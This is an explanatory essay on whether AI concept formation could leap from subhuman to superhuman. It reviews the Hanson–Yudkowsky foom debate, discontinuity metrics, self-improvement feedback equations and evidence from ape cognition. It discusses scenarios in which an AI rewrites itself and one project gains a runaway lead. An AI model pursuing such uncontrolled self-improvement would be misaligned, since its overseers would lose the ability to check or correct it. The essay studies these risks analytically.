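# Whether AI concept formation would jump suddenly from subhuman to superhuman, and what the foom debate says about it

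## What a sudden jump in concept formation would mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system forms a concept when it makes a new category or abstraction that helps it predict, explain or prove things. Much of science and mathematics consists of concepts that people formed, and present AI systems learned most of theirs from text and images that people produced. Nobody yet knows whether machines will come to form better concepts than people can or, if they do, whether the ability will climb gradually through the human level or jump from clearly below it to clearly above it.

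Whether concept formation can jump suddenly affects how much people can learn from the AI products already in use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. This is a version of the gradualist claim that commercial AI systems will improve step by step until they are superintelligent. If the claim is right, a company can learn to make its next system safe by watching how people use the current one. If concept formation can jump, a company can't rely on this method, because each of its modest products may only have become better at handling concepts that people supplied. OpenAI agrees that if progress is discontinuous, today's systems call for more caution than their apparent power suggests, and it at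 first held back its language model GPT-2 on that reasoning.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the possibility that human ancestors crossed a critical threshold only when several faculties had each become good enough. An AI could likewise lag in one faculty, such as long-term memory, and gain a great deal once that faculty became good enough. Nobody knows where such a threshold would lie, so nobody can tell from inspecting a current model how close it is.

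The foom debate was an exchange of blog posts in late 2008, mainly between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. "Foom", or hard takeoff, is a rise from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI in hours to a few years, usually because AI is improving AI. In the classic scenario, as *Foom & Doom 1* retells it, one small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. Yudkowsky thought something like this was likely, while Hanson expected a slower and more widely shared rise. According to the reference page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two debated live in 2011, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the exchange as an ebook in 2013, and both men returned to the subject in 2017. They argued about intelligence as a whole and seldom mentioned concept formation by name.

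### Using a concept and making one

A concept is a reusable category or abstraction that lets a system treat many different cases alike for prediction or reasoning. *Categorization and Concepts*, a survey of the psychological research by Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, describes concepts as equivalence classes. For a biologist, for example, "mammal" makes whales and dogs comparable in how they rear young and regulate temperature. On this account, a concept is valuable for how much it lets one infer. A category containing peaches, llamas, telephone answering machines and Ringo Starr would be useless because membership predicts almost nothing. Categories differ in how much they let one infer, so being a concept is a matter of degree.

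Philosophers often require more than this. Shea (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Concepts*, reserves the word "concept" for mental representations that a thinker can recombine in deliberate conscious thought, and notes that animal researchers often look only for behaviour that generalises across a category. The looser usage is more practical for AI because it does not require deciding first whether a neural network is conscious.

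Concept formation means making a concept that nobody gave the system. A language model that writes sensibly about trees is not forming a concept, because the concept of a tree was already in its training text. Goldstone and colleagues remark that even for humans, mainstream research mostly examines how people represent and process concepts in general, and much less how particular concepts come into being.

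Forming a concept can be much harder than using it. Schoolchildren use negative numbers without much trouble, but people took a very long time to form the concept and longer still to accept it. Euclid's books on number theory, from about 300 BCE, contain no sign of negative numbers, according to the timeline *History of Negative Numbers*. Chinese mathematicians had them sometime between 100 BCE and 50 CE. *The Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art* used red rods for positive coefficients and black rods for negative ones, and gave rules for signed numbers. In the third century CE, the Greek mathematician Diophantus called the equivalent of 4*x* + 20 = 0 absurd, though the equation is routine with negative numbers (*x* = −5). NRICH's *The History of Negative Numbers* describes how the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta stated rules for them in the seventh century, and how Francis Maseres still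 complained in 1758 that they obscured the whole theory of equations. De Morgan, Peacock and others began to examine the laws of arithmetic through logical definitions only in the nineteenth century.

The mathematician David Mumford, in *What's so Baffling About Negative Numbers?*, argues against reading that history as a measure of difficulty. He traces the late acceptance of negative numbers in the West to circumstances peculiar to the West, and thinks that different cultures can discover mathematical truths in quite different orders. If so, we can infer little about when a machine would reach a concept from when people did, and an AI system might reach some concept far beyond current mathematics while missing one that every student knows.

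A superhuman concept does its job better than any concept people have, whether or not people can learn it afterwards. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives a possible example. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with a move against the champion Lee Sedol, and it may have been responding to a general pattern on the board that no human had thought of. Nobody has yet worked out what the pattern was, if there was one.

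Such concepts are more likely in some fields than in others. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that people have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics several times since the ancient Greeks, but have hardly changed their concept of a dog. There may be no features much better for picking out dogs than the ones people already use. If this argument is right, a jump in concept formation would be easier to find in mathematics and theoretical science than in the naming of everyday objects.

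The human range is the span of ability from an ordinary person to the best living expert. How quickly machines cross it depends on whether one times a whole field or a single program. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* notes that chess and Go programs took many years to get through the human range. The commenter adds that AlphaZero, a later program that learned from scratch, needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but very little more to become strongly superhuman. *Sudden emergence*, a wiki entry that credits the term to Ben Garfinkel, uses it for a leap to extremely capable systems after a long series of mostly inconsequential ones. The entry distinguishes this from an explosion that starts once AGI exists. A jump in concept formation from subhuman to superhuman would be a sudden emergence in this sense.

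### Three meanings of "sudden"

A change may be sudden in time, when an ability improves more in a few months than it had in the previous several years. It may be sudden relative to input, when a small addition of computing power, data or training steps brings a large gain. Or it may seem sudden to the public, when a new product far outdoes the last one, even if the company's internal progress between the two releases was gradual.

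An invented case shows how progress can be sudden by one measure and steady by another. Suppose a company tests its systems on 100 research problems that seem to require a new concept. Its best system solves 10, and every doubling of computing power adds 5. For two years the company doubles its computing power annually, and the score rises from 10 to 20. Then it opens a new data centre, and its computing power grows sixteenfold in three months. That is four doublings, so the score reaches 40. The score has risen 20 points in three months, after rising 5 points a year, but each doubling still added 5 points. If the company released only the systems that scored 10 and 40, its customers would see a 30-point rise in a single day.

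A sudden jump in ability can also look gradual to customers. Suppose a second company's system stays at 10 through several doublings and reaches 40 on the next. The company sells a restricted version at first and lifts the restrictions over three years, so its customers see steady improvement. This case is more awkward for the gradualist claim, because a smooth record of product releases would be compatible with the jump that the claim rules out.

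Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, but it does not assume that they will grow smoothly over calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, research effort would increase, and capabilities could rise sharply within months while still growing smoothly relative to those inputs. The paper's plan can tolerate some surprises, provided that they are not too large, frequent or general. A jump in concept formation might be too general, because a system that became much better at making concepts would presumably improve in every subject where new concepts help, though nobody has demonstrated this.

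The word "continuous" causes much of the confusion. In AI forecasting it usually means "in line with the past trend", but MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects that people often hear it as "slow". OpenAI calls progress continuous on that page, but also expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. Predicting a change that large would not by itself make it manageable. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's statement of the continuous view, that merely very powerful AI will exist before incredibly powerful AI does, probably by years. The view requires these intermediate systems to exist, but the post adds that the length of the gap is not essential to the definition.

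OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects the systems of the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" in *An Alien Mind*. The same essay attributes long-run progress to scaling AI to larger computers. These claims are compatible, because capability can follow computing power fairly closely and still arrive in big steps if each new system uses far more computing power than the last.

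### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. The definition comes from the research group AI Impacts, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the arithmetic:

size of discontinuity = (new level − last level) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last level

In AI Impacts' worked example, progress had averaged 2 units a year, the last data point was 600 units five years ago, and a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. By the same calculation, the data centre in the invented case produced 20 points at an earlier rate of 5 a year, which is four years of progress in a quarter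 of a year. The discontinuity is 3.75 years, which is too small to count as moderate but large enough to upset the company's plans.

The measured size of a jump depends heavily on how one draws the earlier trend. AI Impacts finds that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in size if ships had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had already been speeding up along a hyperbolic curve. A short or patchy record can fit either trend, and records of machine concept formation are both short and patchy.

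The formula also fails when the earlier rate of progress is zero, because it then divides by zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside as uninteresting. The first scooter of a new model, for example, takes the number of those scooters from none to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. Concept formation could look like this if one counted only, say, major mathematical frameworks that a machine had invented by itself. AI Impacts argues that an important novelty should also move some broader measure on which progress was already under way, and that one should look for the jump there. It also distinguishes feedback loops from discontinuities. When AI improves AI, each step is only a little faster than the one before, so strictly speaking there is no jump, though people living through it might notice little difference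 between the two.

### Stand-ins for a missing scale

All of these calculations need a number on the vertical axis, but there is no agreed measure of how sophisticated a concept is. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that intelligence in general has the corresponding problem. To get a single score, one must divide mental work into types of task and weight each type, and another division and weighting would be about as plausible and could give a very different score. The same is true of any attempt to say how much more advanced "entropy" is than "tree". Theorists have proposed measures, such as the one in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which would judge a way of dividing up experience by how much redundant description it introduces, but none has become standard. In practice, researchers infer concepts from other things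 they can observe.

One such stand-in is the probe, a simple model that researchers train to detect a concept in a neural network's internal activity. If a probe can detect from that activity whether a chess program's king is safe, the program has something like the concept of king safety. Researchers can repeat the measurement at different points in training to find when a concept appeared. But somebody has to label the examples, which limits the method to concepts people already have. Hewitt and colleagues add that researchers like to find humanlike concepts in networks. For example, a unit in one network that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well became known as the "sentiment neuron", although what it tracked probably differs systematically from the human notion of sentiment.

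Teachability testing is meant to find concepts that probes miss. Researchers extract a candidate concept from a machine, teach it to a person, and see whether the person can apply it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes a test for a superhuman chess concept in which the learner sees a new board position and judges whether or how far the concept applies, and the answer is compared with the machine's own value. Hewitt and colleagues report that four top grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero through a process of this kind. Success is good evidence that a concept was new and real, but failure is hard to interpret because the concept may have been noise or may have been too far beyond what the learner knew. A very large jump would produce concepts that are too far beyond what people know.

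Counting the problems a system solves measures what people care about without looking inside the system, but a system may solve a hard problem by long search with old concepts. Pass-or-fail marking can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. If an answer takes ten steps and earns credit only when every step is right, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time scores about 11%, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time scores about 60%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews evidence that many reported leaps in language models shrink when researchers replace all-or-nothing scoring. It also concedes that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a single false step invalidates a proof.

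Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. Better concepts should lower it, and researchers can track small changes in it across models of very different sizes. But it is an imperfect guide to performance. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests, for example, depends partly on how a model spreads its probability over the wrong answers, which weakens the link between loss and score. Loss is also an average over all the data, and very little of the world's text is about any one branch of mathematics, so a concept that transformed one branch might hardly change the loss.

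## The 2008 foom debate and what it implies about concepts

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century, and both expected an economy that included it to grow much faster than today's. Their dispute about foom rested on a disagreement about whether a mind consists mostly of architecture or content. "Architecture" means the basic design of a mind, including the algorithms by which it learns and reasons. "Content" means what the mind has learned or inherited, such as facts, skills and habits.

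A particular concept, such as "mammal", is content, while the procedure that makes new concepts is part of the architecture. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky put it this way, but the distinction makes it possible to apply an argument about intelligence as a whole to concept formation.

### Yudkowsky's argument for a local jump

In the posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky starts from optimisation power, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Reassembling a car's parts at random would almost never produce a vehicle, but an engineer can find one of the rare arrangements that work. Natural selection does something similar with animals, far more slowly. Yudkowsky treats intelligence as this ability to find improbably good designs and plans.

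Insight makes the search faster. Yudkowsky uses the word to mean knowledge about the structure of the space being searched. His example is calculus, which makes a whole range of physics problems easier. Natural selection has no insight and only tries small variations on the present design. Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* draws the same contrast in chess. The computer Deep Blue searched the raw tree of possible moves, while the champion Garry Kasparov searched "the compressed regularities of chess". Those regularities are effectively concepts, since each lets a player treat many positions alike.

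Natural selection built the human brain, the brain invented methods such as science, and those methods produced the knowledge people used to build bridges. Each step did little to improve the ones before it. The person who discovered Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, could not rewire a human brain to follow it. An AI might be able to rewire itself. Suppose its programmers ask it to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI itself runs on such an algorithm, so it can install the new version and begin the next task with a better memory.

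Yudkowsky thought that some such loops would stall. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, might speed itself up by 50% and then be unable to improve further. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko improved some of its own rules and also stalled. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would either stall like this or explode, because a moderate pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He expected the explosion to begin in earnest when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook.

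People would have to bring the AI to that point, and Yudkowsky thought they could do it with a few deep insights about how minds work. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, collects his statements on how many. At the live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, he said about ten, and allowed that one or two might be the important ones. He did not expect hardware to cause a delay, and in 2008 he guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the day, or maybe even on one from 1996. His 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, still ranked a better-designed mind above a larger or faster one, and either of those above a greater number of minds.

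The last step in Yudkowsky's argument explains why one project would pull ahead, and it depends directly on how AIs form concepts. If two AIs running identical source code saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of the apple and build further ideas on it. Their thoughts would then in effect be written in different languages, though they could start to build a common vocabulary by looking at the same apple together. The barrier would be much higher between AIs with different architectures, and it would apply to improvements in code as well as to learned content. A project that made a breakthrough would therefore keep and compound its gains, because rivals could not easily copy them. Yudkowsky put the timescale at weeks or hours.

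### Hanson's argument for accumulated content

Hanson replied first with a case from the history of computing. He asked readers to imagine a firm called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses them to make still better tools, and keeps everything to itself until it can dominate most industries. The computer scientist Douglas Engelbart came closer to trying this than anyone else Hanson knew of. Engelbart proposed in 1962 to use computers to build mutually improving tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

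Engelbart had most of the key insights, so Hanson thought a lack of insight could not explain the failure. Effective tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the difference was how strongly a system's output feeds back into its own workings, and a better mouse does not improve its inventor's brain. This answer means that the Engelbart case is not evidence for or against his theory, and no clear example of a strong feedback loop existed in 2008.

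Hanson later compared minds to cities. By one estimate, the land in and around New York City was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the people there had organised themselves. Hanson thought that minds, like cities, work well because a great many details are right. A city's high value therefore doesn't imply that a genius could use a theory of cities to build a far better one and take over the world with the profits. He expected the sizes of insights to follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones, and he considered powerful architectural insights rare.

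At Jane Street, Hanson gave a more direct argument for content. He imagined a group of people who received some architectural improvements to their brains and went to live in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them, because it has a vast stock of culture and they would have to start again. Yudkowsky had argued shortly before that humans outcompeted other animals because of their architecture, and that a species without it could not really compete. The two examples are compatible, since a group could need the right architecture to accumulate content at all, and the winner among groups that have it could depend on their content.

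Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about Cyc, Lenat's later project to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier work that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed replacing every English word in a system with an arbitrary symbol and seeing what the system could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as before. Cyc might still count and check simple logic, but its symbol for "apple" would mean nothing. Hanson objected that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it was not a fair test of knowledge.

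Finally, Hanson attributed growth to the whole economy. The pioneers of farming and industry had gained a much smaller lead over everyone else than the first living things had, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily between competitors. He also expected AI designs to converge. New technologies tend to appear in many forms before people settle on a few that work, after which improvements spread more easily.

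Hanson's forecast was also one of rapid change. Yudkowsky took Hanson's trends to imply an economy that doubled every month. Hanson found it hardest to believe that a single AI could double in an hour. Growth by a factor of a thousand takes about ten doublings, so it would take about ten months at Hanson's pace and ten hours at Yudkowsky's. Ten months would give other firms and governments time to respond.

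Hanson tried to test the two views against history. He reasoned that if changes in the optimising process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have accelerated growth far more than farming or industry did. In his data, the three accelerations were similar in size. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to derive such a prediction, and that growth is a poor measure of how good a design is. A wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy may be a better wolf, but the same territory will support fewer of them. The objection is reasonable, but it left his theory without a test that both men accepted.

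### From intelligence to concept formation

The debate's implications for concept formation are mostly inferred. Suppose Yudkowsky was right that intelligence depends on a few deep insights, and suppose one of them is a compact algorithm for forming concepts. Given observations in any subject, the algorithm would produce the categories that best predict them. Before anyone found it, AI systems would depend on concepts that people supplied or on slow search. Finding it could produce a jump from subhuman to superhuman, because the systems could then improve in many subjects at once and nothing about the algorithm would make them stop within the human range.

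If Hanson was right, the ability to form concepts would consist largely of concepts formed earlier, together with many small techniques for particular subjects. For example, a mathematician who has the concepts of ratio, function and limit can form the concept of a derivative, but probably couldn't without them. No single discovery could supply all of these concepts and techniques, so a machine would become superhuman at concept formation by accumulating more of them than people have. Its makers and customers would see much of the accumulation as it happened.

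Yudkowsky came close to discussing a sudden jump in concept formation when he doubted that specialised AIs could do research. He thought an AI with humanlike ability in biology research would need a whole mind, because forming new hypotheses and using very high-level abstractions draw on many faculties. He compared a specialised research AI to an economy that could make only toasters. If he was right, the commercial products that came before such a mind might show little of its ability to form concepts.

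He also described outcomes that should not happen if his analysis was right. In one, programmers push an AI to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without an explosion. This is close to the gradualist claim. If concept formation also improved this smoothly, that would count heavily against him.

During the debate, Yudkowsky looked at economic growth models, some of which assume that people produce new ideas by combining existing ones. If they combine them three at a time, 10 ideas allow 120 combinations and 100 allow 161,700. There are soon far more combinations than anyone can examine, so progress depends on the number of people looking. That would support Hanson's position, since an economy has more people looking than any one team does. Yudkowsky complained that the formula was useless as an account of where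 ideas come from. He was right, because it does not distinguish useful combinations from useless ones. But he had no algorithm that could do so either, and he and Hanson disagreed about whether a compact one exists.

The two views can also be combined. A compact algorithm might exist but still need an enormous amount of content before it could form any concept that people lack. Discovering it would then not cause an immediate jump, though one might come later, depending on how long a machine needed to absorb what people already know.

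### The feedback equation

A self-improvement loop could speed up concept formation on either view, since better concepts help in making further ones. Yudkowsky wrote the loop as a differential equation, dy/dt = f(y), in which the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached. His illustration was a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows by the same amount each year, but if the owner buys more bonds with it, the holding grows exponentially. A simple version of the equation uses a power:

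dI/dt = I^p, starting from I = 1

Here I is the level of intelligence, t is time in arbitrary units, and p is how strongly current intelligence speeds up further gains. Doubling I multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^p, which is about 1.4 if p = 0.5, 2 if p = 1, and about 2.8 if p = 1.5. If p = 0, the system's intelligence doesn't affect the rate, as when human engineers do all the work at a steady pace.

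Two opposing effects determine p. A smarter system is better at finding improvements, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. If the ability to find them grows as I^a and their difficulty grows as I^b, then p = a − b. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is largely about this balance, which Yudkowsky called the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

For p = 1 the solution is I = e^t, and for any other value it is I = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p)). The three cases develop as follows:

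| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 1.0 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |

At t = 2, intelligence reaches 4 if p = 0.5 and about 7.4 if p = 1, but it becomes infinite if p = 1.5. No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, and Yudkowsky said he did not mean such equations literally. When p = 1.5, some limit outside the equation, such as the supply of hardware, must slow the growth before t = 2.

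The first row shows one reason nobody could measure p in advance. At t = 0.2 the three curves are within about 2% of one another, so researchers would have to measure intelligence more precisely than that to tell them apart. By the time the difference became obvious, the fastest system would be about to far surpass the others.

There was also no agreed unit for I. Hanson doubted that a single "smarts" parameter could summarise what diverse AIs can do, and without such a measure p has no definite value. If researchers adopted a new scale equal to the square of the old one, a p of 0.5 would become 0.75, even though the machines had not changed. Throughout history up to 2008, human brains had stayed roughly the same while knowledge grew, so there was no example of a strong loop from which to estimate p. The value of p might also change as a system improved.

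The power equation also misses the stalling that Yudkowsky thought likely for weak systems. His comparison with a nuclear chain reaction describes it better. Suppose each improvement leads on average to k further ones. If k = 0.5, a first improvement produces a total of two, counting itself, and the process dies out. If k = 0.9994, the total is about 1,700. If k = 1.0006, the total has no limit. This is a threshold effect, because a difference of about a tenth of one per cent in k separates a long but finite run from an explosion.

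One reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that a growth rate can take any value, so the equation contains no line between slow and fast and no narrow "keyhole" for a moderate takeoff. Another asked how Yudkowsky could call a moderate takeoff unlikely when he admitted he could not calculate the trajectory. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate how small a gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. But that estimate requires some idea of how likely the various paths are, and Yudkowsky offered arguments about which growth rates were plausible without a measured distribution of them.

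Other critics expected the loop to hit a ceiling. *Why AI may not foom* points out that a program already running at 25% of the greatest possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2013) that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. Commenters there replied that the ceiling might be far above human intelligence. That seems right, because a process can pass through the human range very fast before it levels off. The efficiency argument also applies less well to concepts than to speed, since a good new concept may replace a calculation instead of making it run faster.

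Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled these questions. In *New report*, the 2013 announcement of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he listed the minimum conditions for starting a foom as a "great open uncertainty".

### How the predictions have fared

1a3orn reviewed the debate by asking whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's followers would have been more surprised by the years after 2008, and concluded that Hanson probably did a little better overall. The results on particular predictions are more useful, though many of the readers who replied disagreed with them.

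Hanson was most clearly wrong about Cyc. In 2008 he wrote that AIs able to use Cyc's database should be feasible well before AIs able to use random human writings, but large language models learn from an enormous quantity of ordinary writing and don't need Cyc. He also called it "pure fantasy" that one could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. The success of language models is strong evidence against that opinion, because a fairly simple neural network learned to work across many subjects.

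The same language models support Hanson's belief that content is important, since they became general by absorbing much of what people have written. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, showed how little accumulated human knowledge was worth. 1a3orn counts AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky, but would give language models more weight if they prove to be the better guide to general intelligence, and declares no winner. One respondent sides with Hanson on this point because the leading systems of 2023 relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly did not create new knowledge.

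The review finds that Hanson was right about computing power and Yudkowsky quite wrong. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. In a follow-up comment, 1a3orn estimates that algorithms became 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2020, by one measure from image recognition, while the computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold. A dissenting reader imagined sending either modern chips or modern research papers back to 2008, and thought the papers would have helped more.

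Another reader noted that a laptop can run a language model once a large computer has trained it. A neural network forms its concepts mainly in training and uses them when it runs, so Yudkowsky's desktop computer may be enough for using advanced concepts, even if forming them takes a data centre.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether AIs can exchange what they have learned. 1a3orn calls this a clear win for Hanson. AI developers converged on one main design, the transformer, and they routinely reuse parts of one network in another. Some readers would have given the point to Yudkowsky, arguing that averaging two networks works only if the two began their training together, and that companies still train most large models from scratch.

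Another reply cited an experiment that closely resembles Yudkowsky's story of the apple. Researchers connected an image network to a language network with a linear mapping, about the simplest translation possible, and left both networks unchanged. The mapping worked well, even though the two networks may have represented things differently. This is good evidence that separately trained networks can form compatible concepts of ordinary things. However, both networks learned from material that people made, so the result is weaker evidence about concepts that no person has.

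It is harder to judge whether progress came from a few insights or many. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the language model GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which seems to fit Hanson's view. But a reader replied that the central idea of the transformer was very simple, and expected someone to match GPT-4 within two or three years using simple code and at most two new insights. Both accounts could be right, since a simple idea may need a lot of engineering before it works at scale.

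Yudkowsky has claimed that GPT-3 was a more extreme case of his view than he had argued for, because it was simpler and generalised more widely than the systems he had described to Hanson. 1a3orn searched the debate for a clear prediction of this kind and did not find one. Yudkowsky has also admitted that in the 2010s deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the picture he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than his arguments. The gains also count against his account of the cause, because they came with far more computing power than he had thought necessary.

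Most of this evidence concerns how machines acquire concepts that people already had. Two of the readers disagreed about whether the same training could take a machine beyond those concepts. One said that a perfect imitator of chimpanzees would still be less intelligent than a human, so a perfect imitator of human text need not be more intelligent than the people who wrote it. The other replied that much writing reports facts about the world, and that predicting it perfectly would require a model of whatever produced those facts. If the second reader is right, a language model could form a concept that none of the people who wrote its training text had, because the concept made their reports easier to predict. Training would reward the model for using the concept, but not directly for explaining it.

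## The evolution of human intelligence

Human evolution is the only known case in which animal concepts developed into human ones. Chimpanzees have never invented arithmetic, while humans, who are related to them, formed the concepts of prime number, gravity and gene. Yudkowsky and others treat this as evidence that a modest change in a mind can cause a jump in its abilities.

### The argument from brain size

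The argument's current form is in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Human and chimpanzee brains share their main parts, including the visual cortex, the amygdala and the hippocampus. Humans have some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but no separate engineering module that would explain why only they have been to the Moon. The main visible difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Human brains grew gradually, yet an enormous gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a threshold effect and infer that AI can probably have one too.

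Biologists broadly agree that few, if any, features of human anatomy are unique in kind. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, a 2024 review, describes how hard it is to find such a feature in either human anatomy or behaviour.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander's account of a later debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase produced only a cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Alexander also maps 500 million years of animal evolution onto the history of AI since 1955, which makes the seven million years between chimpanzee and human equivalent to about one year. The comparison is forced, as he says, because nothing ties the two rates together.

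A three- or fourfold increase in size isn't special in AI either. By the supplement's figures, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That 1,200-fold increase equals between five and six successive increases as large as the one from chimpanzee to human brains. The models became much more useful, but in the supplement's view, none of these increases took AI "all the way". It lists possible explanations for what made the difference in humans, including communication, a grasp of abstract concepts, and something no one has considered. It also notes that AIs had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so what was a threshold for human ancestors may not be one for AIs.

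The comparison also shows only that a lineage reached human concepts, which leaves open whether a machine that crossed the same threshold would stop nearby or go far beyond it.

### What apes can and cannot learn

If the threshold had to do with concepts, apes should be unable to form some concepts however long they train. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that this is the case. They think many animals can learn relations they perceive, such as one object being bigger than another, but only people reason about relations between relations or about causes that nobody can see.

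Much of the dispute is about the concept of sameness. In one standard test, an animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and should then choose BB over CD. If it sees EF, it should choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with more objects. But an animal could pass without any concept of sameness, by picking the display that is about as varied as the one it saw first.

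An experiment with two baboons and two people supports that explanation. Both species learned the task with displays of 16 icons, all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did as well as before, but the baboons fell to chance on "different" while still recognising "same". Entropy, the usual measure of variety, may explain why. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits, and 16 different ones have 4 bits. Two identical icons still have 0 bits, but two different ones have only 1, which is harder to distinguish from 0. In another study, baboons that had already learned to sort pictures by sameness, and objects into food and non-food, needed an average of 14,576 more trials to learn to judge whether two objects belonged to the same category. A person with a general concept of sameness would presumably have needed very few.

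The evidence on whether apes understand causes is similar. Experimenters put food in a transparent tube with a hole in the middle, and seven chimpanzees had to push it out with a stick without losing it down the hole. Three learned to do so as adults. When the experimenters turned the tube over, leaving the hole on top and harmless, none of the seven showed any sign of treating it differently. Three-year-old children solve the original task within a few trials. The best evidence that an ape can reason by analogy comes from one chimpanzee, Sarah, who reportedly judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Nobody has repeated that result. In later tests with coloured shapes, Sarah was counting how many features had changed and ignoring which ones.

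*Darwin's mistake* appeared with replies from other researchers. In one, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton objected that nobody gives adult humans these tests under the conditions animals face. They also pointed to Guillem, a rook that solved two altered versions of a tube task, one without error. But the other rooks failed when the familiar visual cues were missing, and none passed a follow-up. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) suggested that animals might do better if they first had whatever experiences lead children to relational thought.

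Newer experiments have narrowed the gap in reasoning. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, found that chimpanzees can infer what is in one of two cups after learning what is in the other. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, found that chimpanzees change their minds about where food is when new evidence is stronger than the old, and keep their first belief when it is weaker. Results on hidden physical properties are less clear. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* (2026) tested whether apes can work out that a hidden breadstick is broken, and only one of 12 succeeded in the first experiment. More succeeded after the procedure was changed, though they may have been learning a trick. Weighing evidence about food is also a different ability from forming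 a concept such as gravity.

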